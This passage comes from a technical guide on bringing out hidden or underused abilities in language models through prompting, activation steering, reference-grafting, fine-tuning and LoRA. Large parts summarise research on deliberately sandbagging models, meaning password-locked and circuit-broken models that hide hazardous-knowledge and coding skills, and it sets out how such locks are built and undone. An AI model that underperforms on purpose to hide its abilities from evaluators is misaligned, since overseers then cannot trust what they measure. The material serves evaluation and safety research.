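Petrov and colleagues prove this for prefix-tuning, a stronger form of prompting that trains vectors and inserts them at every layer. A simpler version, the soft prompt, inserts trained vectors only at the input. Both take little storage but require access to the model's internals. An ordinary text prompt is a special case of either, so it has at least the same limits.

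They checked the theory on very small models. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of its test sequences right. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model's one attention head attended to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix could not reverse that order.

Another small model was trained on four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so it scored about 25% on each. Adding a single vector as a prefix raised its score on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. A good prompt has a similar effect on a chat model that has the right skill but is using another one.

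Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on a new task, sorting and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with a count of how often it appeared. In a four-layer model where the prefix scored 0% on this counting task, a LoRA adapter with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92%, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the prefix's failure.

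The strict limit applies to one attention layer at a time. A prefix changes the first layer's output, so the second layer receives different input and may distribute its attention differently. Petrov and colleagues show that this gives prompts more influence, though still less than fine-tuning has. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the common summary that prefixes can't alter attention, and reports large changes when the prefix is long compared with the input. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because both describe the output as a mixture of the old output and the prefix's contribution. A long prefix can take most of the attention, which greatly changes the overall pattern even if the content tokens' ranking by attention stays the same.

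Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mostly toy problems and that how far the limits apply to large models remains an open question. A large model has learned so many skills that a task that looks new to the user may be a combination of existing ones. The theory is therefore a reason to expect prompts to favour existing skills, but a user can't use it to predict whether a particular task is out of reach of prompting.

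### Steering the internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. The user usually runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that produces the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages each set's activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a vector that points towards the wanted behaviour. The user then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes its answer, and tries several strengths, since too much steering damages the text. Steering requires the weights, or at least a service that exposes the activations, so it is mostly an option for open models.

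*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, steering by changing the activations of one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding one token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed. The match becomes less accurate as the model's state moves away from the one used to calculate the change.

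They then tried steering for only a short stretch, beginning at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Sometimes steering one token was enough. Prompting remained competitive, and it is far easier to set up. The experiments measured control over behaviour, such as the format of a final answer, not whether steering can recover a hidden skill.

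### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King describe the earlier paper's benchmark and dispute part of its conclusion.

The benchmark has two kinds of test model, password-locked and circuit-broken. The password-locked models for multiple choice hide answers to WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security. A circuit-broken model is a password-locked model with additional training that diverts its activations from their normal course whenever the password is missing. Developers first used circuit-breaking to stop models producing harmful answers, and Hofstätter and colleagues adopted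 it to make the lock harder to undo.

On the multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability, but steering failed. On code generation, Le and colleagues report that only fine-tuning succeeded. The difference makes sense, because a multiple-choice answer needs one correct letter, while a program needs a long series of correct tokens and the lock can interfere with any of them. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

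### Reference-grafting

Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because the benchmark used the wrong kind. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations, whatever their current values. Reference-grafting instead sets them to the values they have when the model is answering properly.

The researchers first record activations for about 40 paired runs, with the model answering properly in one and badly in the other. The average difference gives a direction, v, at each layer. The position of any activation h along that direction is a single number, h·v, and its average over the good runs is the target, t. During a new run, the software removes the current position and writes in the target:

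new h = h − (h·v)v + t v

A search then picks the five layers where grafting brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those of the good runs. On Llama-3-8B, grafting at those five layers closed the whole gap, but grafting at every candidate layer closed only 45% of it.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state sits at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state at +68. Le and colleagues moved the activations gradually from one to the other. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around +31, 61% of the way across. Setting the position to zero, another common form of steering, covers only 29% of the distance, which is below this threshold and leaves the model locked. Adding a vector could unlock it in principle if the user guessed the right length, but a moderate push would barely improve accuracy, so the method would seem to have failed.

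| Test model | Share of the gap that grafting recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94% to 101% |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked Mistral-7B models, multiple choice | 99% and 94% |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | 44% |
| Three locked models specialised in code | 92% to 105% |
| Locked general model (Qwen3-4B), code | 39% |
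| Circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, multiple choice | −11% |

Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on the same eleven models, so grafting matched it without changing any weights. This overturns the earlier conclusion about steering for password-locked multiple-choice models. The results on two of the benchmark's own models are especially useful because Le and colleagues did not design those locks, though the method still fell well short on Gemma.

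The code results only narrow the earlier conclusion. The locked code models were built for the experiments, and their locks seem to have been fairly easy to undo, since setting the position to zero recovered more than 90% of the gap on two of the three specialised models. Grafting also made the general model's code worse when the password was present. Nobody has shown that grafting works on a harder code lock.

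Steering fails on circuit-broken models because the diversion happens again on every pass through the model, so later layers undo a fixed correction to earlier ones. On the benchmark's own circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the probability of each answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35%. Anyone testing steering should therefore read complete answers as well as score the first token.

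Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, which fits poorly with the earlier recommendation of fine-tuning. Differences between the two groups' models and training runs may explain the discrepancy, but the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning will work.

The biggest obstacle for someone with an ordinary underperforming model is getting good runs. Password-locked models produce them on demand, but an ordinary user has to find a prompt that works at least occasionally. Two to five pairs were enough in these experiments. The good runs can come from another subject, since a direction taken from school science questions also worked on hazardous biology. But they must involve the same cause of failure. A direction taken from models told to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in models trained to answer wrongly. Le and colleagues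 have not tested the method on models that underperform without anyone having arranged it.

### Signs that prompting has run out

The best-scoring of many prompts will usually score above its true success rate, which makes it easy to keep trying prompts for too long. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the user tries each on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 63% on average, even though it is no better than the others. The user should choose a prompt on one set of tasks and measure it on another. If new prompts keep raising the best score on the first set but do no better on the second, further rewording is probably a waste of time.

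A plateau is stronger evidence that prompting has reached its limit if the prompts differ in kind. Ten rewordings of one instruction test much less than an instruction, a set of examples, a prefilled opening and a document layout. Another sign is that extra examples change the style of the answers but leave the same errors in the reasoning, which suggests that the model has recognised the task and still can't do it. Where the service provides token probabilities, the user can check whether any of the prompts makes a known right answer more likely. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is progress even if the answer never appears in a sample, but if no prompt changes the probability, the user has a reason to stop trying prompts.

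Sometimes the only prompts that work are ones that supply the missing knowledge or do the hard step for the model. These prompts may work well for getting a job done, but they do not elicit the model's own ability.

A model may still have the skills for a task when prefix-tuning fails, although Petrov and colleagues suggest that it probably lacks one of them. Le and colleagues trained a soft prompt on their circuit-broken model and recovered no more than 2% of the gap, yet the same model scored within four points of its original accuracy when given the password. The code models in *The Elicitation Game* also kept an ability that fine-tuning could recover but prompts could not. When prompts stop helping, it is therefore worth trying a small fine-tuning run before concluding that the ability is absent.

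## Fine-tuning a model to show what it can do

Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, by continuing its training on a small amount of new data. It requires open weights or a provider that still offers fine-tuning. The user also needs either good answers for the model to copy or a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Demonstrations or rewards

A user with good answers can use them as demonstrations, which are the training examples for SFT. The demonstrations have to be correct, and the model has to be able to imitate them. A model that needs to write out every step of a calculation may learn little from an expert's solution that skips most of them.

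Reinforcement learning requires a grader for the model's own attempts, such as an answer key, software tests or a person, but nobody has to write good answers. The grader can only reward answers the model produces, so the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance.

Suppose the user can afford 1,000 sampled answers. A model that succeeds 1 time in 10 will produce about 100 good answers to reinforce. If it succeeds 1 time in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one good answer is

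1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of cases, every answer scores zero, so training has no better answers to reinforce. The user would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a single success provides little training signal.

An average success rate can also be misleading. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same problem. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each try, about 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one success. But a model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others also averages 10%. Then every group is all successes or all failures, and comparing the answers gives no signal. Before starting a run, the user should sample each problem several times and count how many problems get mixed results.

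Sometimes neither training on demonstrations nor reinforcement learning is practical. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that it may be impossible to produce ideal demonstrations for open-ended work such as research. Reinforcement learning could replace them, but only if somebody can judge the results reliably. Otherwise the user has to train on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the improvement carries over to the open-ended work.

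### Unlocking models with demonstrations

The most thorough test of both methods is the 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues. They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities by further training without the password.

They built each locked model in stages. First they fine-tuned a capable model to do the task well. Then they trained a much smaller model to imitate it, so that the small model at least made a proper attempt. Finally they took a fresh copy of the capable model and trained it to give the strong answers when the prompt contained the password and the small model's answers when it did not. (For multiple-choice questions, the correct answers took the place of the strong model's.)

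The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed both before and after the question. Most of the training prompts without it contained some other phrase, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to respond to the password itself and not to any odd sentence. Training the small model, locking, unlocking and testing each used a separate set of problems, so the recovered scores could not come from memorised test answers.

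Four of the five tasks used pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Number of problems | Source of good demonstrations | Demonstrations that restored most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | A few helped a lot, but the score stayed well below the score with the password |
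| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Correct answers | A few hundred |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU probably needed more because each of its demonstrations contains little information. Picking one of four letters conveys at most two bits, while a program shows the model at every token what a good answer looks like. A single letter is also easier to memorise than a program.

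Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model on a single demonstration for between 256 and 1,024 passes. They chose the number of passes that gave the best average test score over three runs, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high.

The locked model's explanations of faulty programs fell short for a different reason. The strong model had learned this task partly through reinforcement learning, and its explanations were better than the reference ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on the strong model's own explanations, its score without the password came very close to its score with it. Ordinary users seldom have demonstrations that suit the model so well.

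### Whether one unlocking opened other locks

Next they used 512 demonstrations from only one kind of problem, such as algebra, and tested the model on the others. On mathematics, this worked as well as training on every kind of problem. In a model with locks on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of either one also helped unlock the other. On MMLU, the result depended on which group of subjects the demonstrations came from.

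Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each kind had its own password and the model had learned to treat the passwords separately. This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because these locks worked less well. The models scored higher without the password and lower with it than single-password models, especially when the kinds of problem were hard to tell apart.

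When an ordinary model underperforms on a subject that has no demonstrations, fine-tuning it on demonstrations from a related subject may be worth trying. This helps only if the model underperforms on both subjects for the same reason.

### Where weak demonstrations and rewards fell short

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older model that often got the problems wrong. The locked models then outperformed Llama-7B, perhaps because they could not imitate all of its mistakes, but they often scored far lower than they did with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. Training on poor answers can therefore hide an ability as well as reveal one. The same concern applies to a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, since the earlier model's ability may have limited the score.

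For reinforcement learning, they gave each answer a score of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. One method, called expert iteration, worked like this:

1. The model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. The software kept the 64 best answers, choosing at random between ties.
3. The model trained on those 64 answers as if they were demonstrations.
4. The process started again with the improved model, for 50 rounds in all.

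A second method repeatedly sampled two answers to each problem and applied DPO to the pairs. Both methods recovered most of the locked ability in programming and in explaining faults. They did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model rarely solved a problem. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random tokens, because there were no successes to reinforce.

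Giving partial credit, instead of only 1 or 0, made training faster. For programs, though, another language model graded the code, and performance eventually fell because the answers it scored highly were not always correct. Training was also faster when it began with a few demonstrations of middling quality and then switched to rewards, because the demonstrations raised the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start. This worked best when the first stage ended before the model's test score had peaked.

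### How closely a lock resembles an ordinary gap

An ordinary gap may depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password lock, which follows a simple rule. The locked models had also been trained to produce the strong behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore accept that their results are less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones, and that accidental failures may need many more demonstrations to correct.

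Their weak answers made reinforcement learning easier too. The small model had learned to imitate the strong one, so even its weak answers sometimes succeeded. A real model that refuses, or always uses the wrong method, may never produce an answer that earns a reward.

The fifth task tested whether fine-tuning can undo a lock only because fine-tuning put it there. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. They added the lock to some models after the models had learned the task, and trained others with the lock from the start. Training eventually unlocked the second group too, but it took two to four times as much data. This suggests that deeper locks take more data to undo, though we can't tell from such small models how much more a large one would need.

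### Later tests on newer models

Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the one-demonstration experiment on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. One team locked two copies: Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. For each task, a second team repeatedly trained the locked model on a single record of a Claude model solving a problem.

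Fine-tuning restored all of Cedar's locked performance on the tasks tested. A later analysis found that it would also have worked for Oak on the security puzzles, where the score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so training did more than remove the lock.

Models without a lock sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Another, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks, and gained just as much when trained on a programming example instead. A rise of that size after one demonstration is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

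The improvement did not always spread from one task to another. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely raised its score on those puzzles. In most of the earlier experiments, the demonstrations came from a subject that was locked, and when Greenblatt and colleagues left a subject out of the locking, the lock spread to it anyway. Oak, however, already performed normally on everything except the puzzles, so learning from the other demonstrations probably didn't require changing the locked behaviour. A user who suspects a narrow problem needs demonstrations of the task where the problem appears.

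Smaller models have given less consistent results. Le and colleagues closed nearly the whole gap by fine-tuning eleven password-locked models, but fine-tuning did much worse on locked Mistral models in the experiments of Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. These models come from *The Elicitation Game*, and two of them have ordinary password locks:

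| Method | Accuracy, Mistral base | Accuracy, Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the answer | 57% | 50% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| LoRA | 39% ± 12 | 21% ± 11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% ± 17 | 18% ± 4 |

The figures after ± show how much the score varied over five runs. On the second model, full fine-tuning scored below the 25% expected from guessing, while prefilling, which requires almost no resources, reached 50%.

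The number and type of demonstrations may explain much of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues used only a small number of demonstrations, all multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the task on which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred. Niyigaba and colleagues also used fine-tuning as a baseline for their own technique, so they may have put less effort into making fine-tuning work well. Their results are still a good reason to try prefilling before training and to distrust a single training run. When they told a different model, Qwen3-32B, to answer wrongly and then fine-tuned it to answer correctly, its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77% but varied by 32 points from run to run.

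Another complication is that almost any training can loosen a lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of their four main tasks, although those answers demonstrated nothing new. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even fine-tuning on unrelated data undoes ordinary locks on a newer Qwen model.

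### How training can make a model worse

A fine-tuned model sometimes scores lower than the original. The demonstrations may contain mistakes, or the training may target the wrong behaviour. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests, because earlier work had found that this could bring out locked abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally went down.

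Training on good demonstrations can also make a model worse at some tasks if another model wrote them. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained several open models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores for multiple-choice questions and following instructions mostly did not fall, but some of the models did much worse on mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning. This happened even to Qwen models trained on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so imitating a less capable model can't fully explain the drop.

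The researchers tentatively suggest that the training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. During post-training, a model learns to solve problems with its own layout, phrasing and ways of checking its work. If it then picks up another model's habits from chat answers, it has to solve hard problems in a style it has never practised.

They tested this by training the damaged models on a few chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. The answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, but training on them usually restored most of the lost performance. So little unrelated data could hardly have retaught the mathematics, which suggests that the models still had the ability but had lost their usual way of using it. After full fine-tuning, however, one large Llama model regained only part of what it had lost.

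Good demonstrations for elicitation usually come from a stronger model. If a model's score falls after training on the stronger model's answers, the user should check how the trained model now writes its reasoning before deciding that the demonstrations didn't help. Where possible, it is safer to train the model on its own successful answers, which may come from repeated sampling or from a prompt that works only occasionally.

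### Tuning the base model and transferring the change

Developers of open models often publish two sets of weights, the base model and a post-trained version that they call the instruct model. Most people fine-tune the instruct model because it already follows instructions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, found that this often gains little and sometimes does harm. They propose fine-tuning the base model instead, then adding the resulting change to the instruct model:

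new instruct weights = instruct weights + (tuned base weights − base weights)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.51 in the instruct model, and tuning moves the base model's weight to 0.53, the user adds the change of 0.03 to the instruct weight, which gives 0.54. The two models have the same structure, so the user can do this for every weight. This takes no more training than the usual method.

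The transfer is plausible because post-training moves the weights so little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences between the two versions add up to only 1.6% of the combined size of their weights. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 2,000 general examples. With LoRA, the average scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
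| Original instruct model | 73.8 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Instruct model tuned directly | 71.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| Base model tuned, change transferred | 75.9 | 69.7 | 65.0 |

To find out why, Wu and colleagues followed the training of Qwen3-8B step by step. The instruct model's loss started 22.6% higher than the base model's, meaning that it predicted the training answers less well. Its gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the weights, was at first more than three times as large as the base model's but shrank very quickly. By the end, its loss was still 2.4% higher. They conclude that habits from instruction training interfere with learning the new material.

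These measurements are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. The unfamiliar-style explanation could also account for some of them. Direct tuning can overwrite the way an instruct model has learned to answer, while a change learned on the base model may disturb it less. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The advantage also varies a lot. On the same general examples, direct tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall average from 54.8 to 56.0, and the transfer raised it only slightly more, to 56.2. When Qwen3-8B was trained on programming data, the transferred change raised its mathematics average by about three points. Most of that came from one competition, AIME 2024, where its score rose from 20.0% to 36.7%, or from six to eleven of the 30 problems.

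Direct tuning can also work very well when the model starts out poor at the task. On questions about charts, it raised an 11-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 22% to 74%, and the transfer did no better. The transfer is therefore most worth trying when the instruct model is already fairly good and direct tuning has lowered its score. None of these experiments tested whether the transfer can recover a hidden ability.

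It also requires the weights of both versions. Users of commercial models such as Claude have neither. Some open models are released without their base version, and a different model's base can't replace it, because the change works only for weights that had the same starting values.

### A checklist for a fine-tuning run

For the data:

- Check that each demonstration is correct. Use the model's own successful answers if there are enough of them, and a stronger model's if not.
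- Use the same chat template and answer format in training as in the test.
- For long answers, start with between one and sixteen demonstrations. For single-letter answers, plan on a few hundred.
- For reinforcement learning, confirm that a fair number of problems get both successes and failures, and read some of the high-scoring answers to make sure they deserve their scores.

For the held-out tests:

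- Divide the problems into three sets, one for training, one for choosing the settings and the number of passes, and one for a single final test.
- Look for near-copies of the training problems in the test, and for tasks like the tic-tac-toe games where repeating the demonstration is enough to win.
- Run the training at least three times with different random seeds and report every score.
- Test the model before and after on long reasoning problems unrelated to the training, and compare how it writes out its reasoning.

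For the controls:

- Put the same demonstrations in the original model's prompt, and try prefilling. If the score rises as much, there may be no need to train.
- Train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated data. If it improves as much, the content of the demonstrations was not responsible.
- Train a third copy on poor answers in the right format, to find out how much of the gain comes from the format alone.
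- If possible, give the same training to a similar model that has no suspected gap, since ordinary models can gain 10 points from a single example.

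## Choosing a LoRA adapter and knowing its limits

Most people who fine-tune an open model train a LoRA adapter instead of changing every weight, mainly to save memory. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and running averages for each weight, as well as the weight itself. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. But LoRA adds settings to choose, and a badly set adapter can fail to bring out an ability that a better one would recover.

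### How an adapter changes the model

A language model's layers consist mainly of weight matrices. Each one turns a list of numbers, x, into another list, Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096.

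BA is also a sum of r terms, b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ. Each term measures how much of the input lies in one direction, aᵢ, and adds that amount of another direction, bᵢ, to the output. A rank-16 adapter can therefore make 16 independent adjustments to the matrix, while full fine-tuning can make up to 4,096.

A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model's behavior is initially unchanged. BA is multiplied by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the user chooses. With α at 32, this multiplier is 2 at rank 16 but only 0.125 at rank 256. Some people instead set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2.

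Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA's two matrices, A and B, have 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For a matrix with N rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, and LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr. At N = 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% as many at rank 256. This may not make training faster. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and the same batch size (the number of examples per training step).

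After training, the user can add BA to W permanently or keep the adapter as a separate file. A separate adapter is easy to switch off, and one server can run many of them on a single copy of the model.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an older base model, on code and mathematics. They either continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or trained on question-and-answer examples, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. For LoRA, they adapted every type of layer at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and set α to twice the rank. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

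| Training data | Test | Best score, full fine-tuning | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Writing short programs | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematical text | School word problems | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code questions and answers | Writing short programs | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | School word problems | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Lower ranks did worse on the code questions. After four passes through the data, rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%. On the mathematics questions, rank 64 was enough to reach 62.4%.

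LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7%. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%. After training on mathematics, the fully fine-tuned and rank-256 LoRA models differed by less than one point. When the models wrote 50 solutions to each programming problem, the LoRA model produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the base model.

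Thinking Machines Lab tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In its main supervised runs, the lab made one pass through a set of instruction examples and a set of reasoning examples, and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. It measured how well each model predicted the training answers, not how many test problems it solved. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Lower ranks kept up at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind.

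The company concludes that LoRA performs like full fine-tuning if the adapter has enough capacity for the data and covers all the layers, especially the MLP layers. The MLP layers process each token separately, between the attention steps, and contain most of the model's weights. An attention-only adapter at rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter at rank 128, although each had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention layers to an MLP adapter did not improve performance.

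Much of the conflict disappears when the runs being compared use similar data. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA at rank 256 scored nearly the same as full fine-tuning on question-and-answer data, and that even lower ranks matched it on a broad mixture of chat and task examples. Both groups found that MLP layers matter more than attention layers and that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. LoRA did clearly worse when the training resembled pre-training, and Thinking Machines Lab agrees that it falls behind there. The poor results for low ranks on code are harder to reconcile. Training loss may be too coarse to show differences that affect whether a program passes every test.

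Large batches can also make LoRA perform worse than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that the gap between the two was small at a batch size of 32 and grew at larger sizes. Raising the rank did not close it. Both methods did best with small batches, so most users can avoid the problem.

### Setting the learning rate

Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. It has no adequate theory of why, and its attempted derivation gives a ratio that depends on the model's width, unlike the measured ratio.

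Short runs seem to need an even higher rate, because B starts at zero and changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. The company's preliminary evidence suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of fewer than roughly 100 steps. Many attempts to elicit an ability from a few demonstrations would be that short. If 0.00002 works for full fine-tuning, the user could start at 0.0002 for a long LoRA run and 0.0003 for a short one. Someone who copies the full fine-tuning rate may see little improvement and wrongly conclude that LoRA can't elicit the ability.

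Whether the rate should change with the rank depends on α. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives two rules for the usual way of starting an adapter and finds support for both in experiments:

- With α fixed, the best rate stays about the same at every rank.
- With α proportional to the rank, the best rate falls as 1/√r, so it halves each time the rank quadruples.

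*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) provides a check on the second rule. Its rank study set α to twice the rank and selected a learning rate for each rank on mathematics questions. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the selected rate fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. The rank rose 256-fold, so the rule predicts 0.001 / √256, or about 0.00006.

By the same rule, when α is twice the rank, the best learning rate at rank 16 is about four times the best rate at rank 256. Comparing ranks at a single learning rate would therefore favour whichever rank that rate suits.

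Researchers still disagree about which α to use. For rank 256 on code, Biderman and colleagues found that an α of 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used 32 throughout and could not improve on it. Anyone copying settings from either group should copy α and the learning rate together.

### How much information an adapter can hold

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, July 2026) measured the capacity of adapters in bits. The researchers trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so each sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored information about that sequence. If the trained model needs 200 bits to encode it, the model has stored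 the other 504. To find the capacity, the researchers added up the stored bits across all sequences and used more sequences until the total stopped growing.

They did this on a language model with only 2.2 million parameters, which let them train for 256,000 steps:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
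| LoRA, MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| A trained prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

How much an adapter can store depends on where its parameters are as well as how many it has. With about the same number of parameters, the MLP adapter stored 50% more than the attention adapter. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate and might do better with other settings.

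The trained prompt stored less than one kilobyte, about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA adapter of similar size. Tan and colleagues ran this test only once, on 64 sequences, but the result fits the earlier evidence that prompts are better at selecting skills a model already has than at adding new ones.

With these figures, the rank-16 adapter for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can hold:

131,072 × 2.0 bits = 262,144 bits ≈ 33 kilobytes

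131,072 × 3.4 bits ≈ 446,000 bits ≈ 56 kilobytes

At 3.95 bits per weight, full fine-tuning of the same matrix could store about 8.3 megabytes. A real adapter usually covers a couple of hundred matrices. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can hold at least 10 megabytes. They tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation. Their measurements were still rising slowly when training stopped, so they are lower bounds.

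Thinking Machines Lab gives a rough way to estimate how much capacity a dataset needs. Language models typically have an error of about one bit per token on such data, so memorising a dataset takes roughly as many bits as it has tokens. The 20 billion tokens of raw code would therefore take about 20 billion bits to memorise, though learning the general pattern should take fewer. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and can hold roughly 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits, so limited capacity is a plausible reason why LoRA fell behind.

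However, limited capacity doesn't explain the low scores after training on code questions. Those 73 million tokens would need at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter, with 160 million parameters, can store more than four times that. Yet it scored eight points below a rank-256 adapter. A user should therefore treat the capacity estimate as a minimum.

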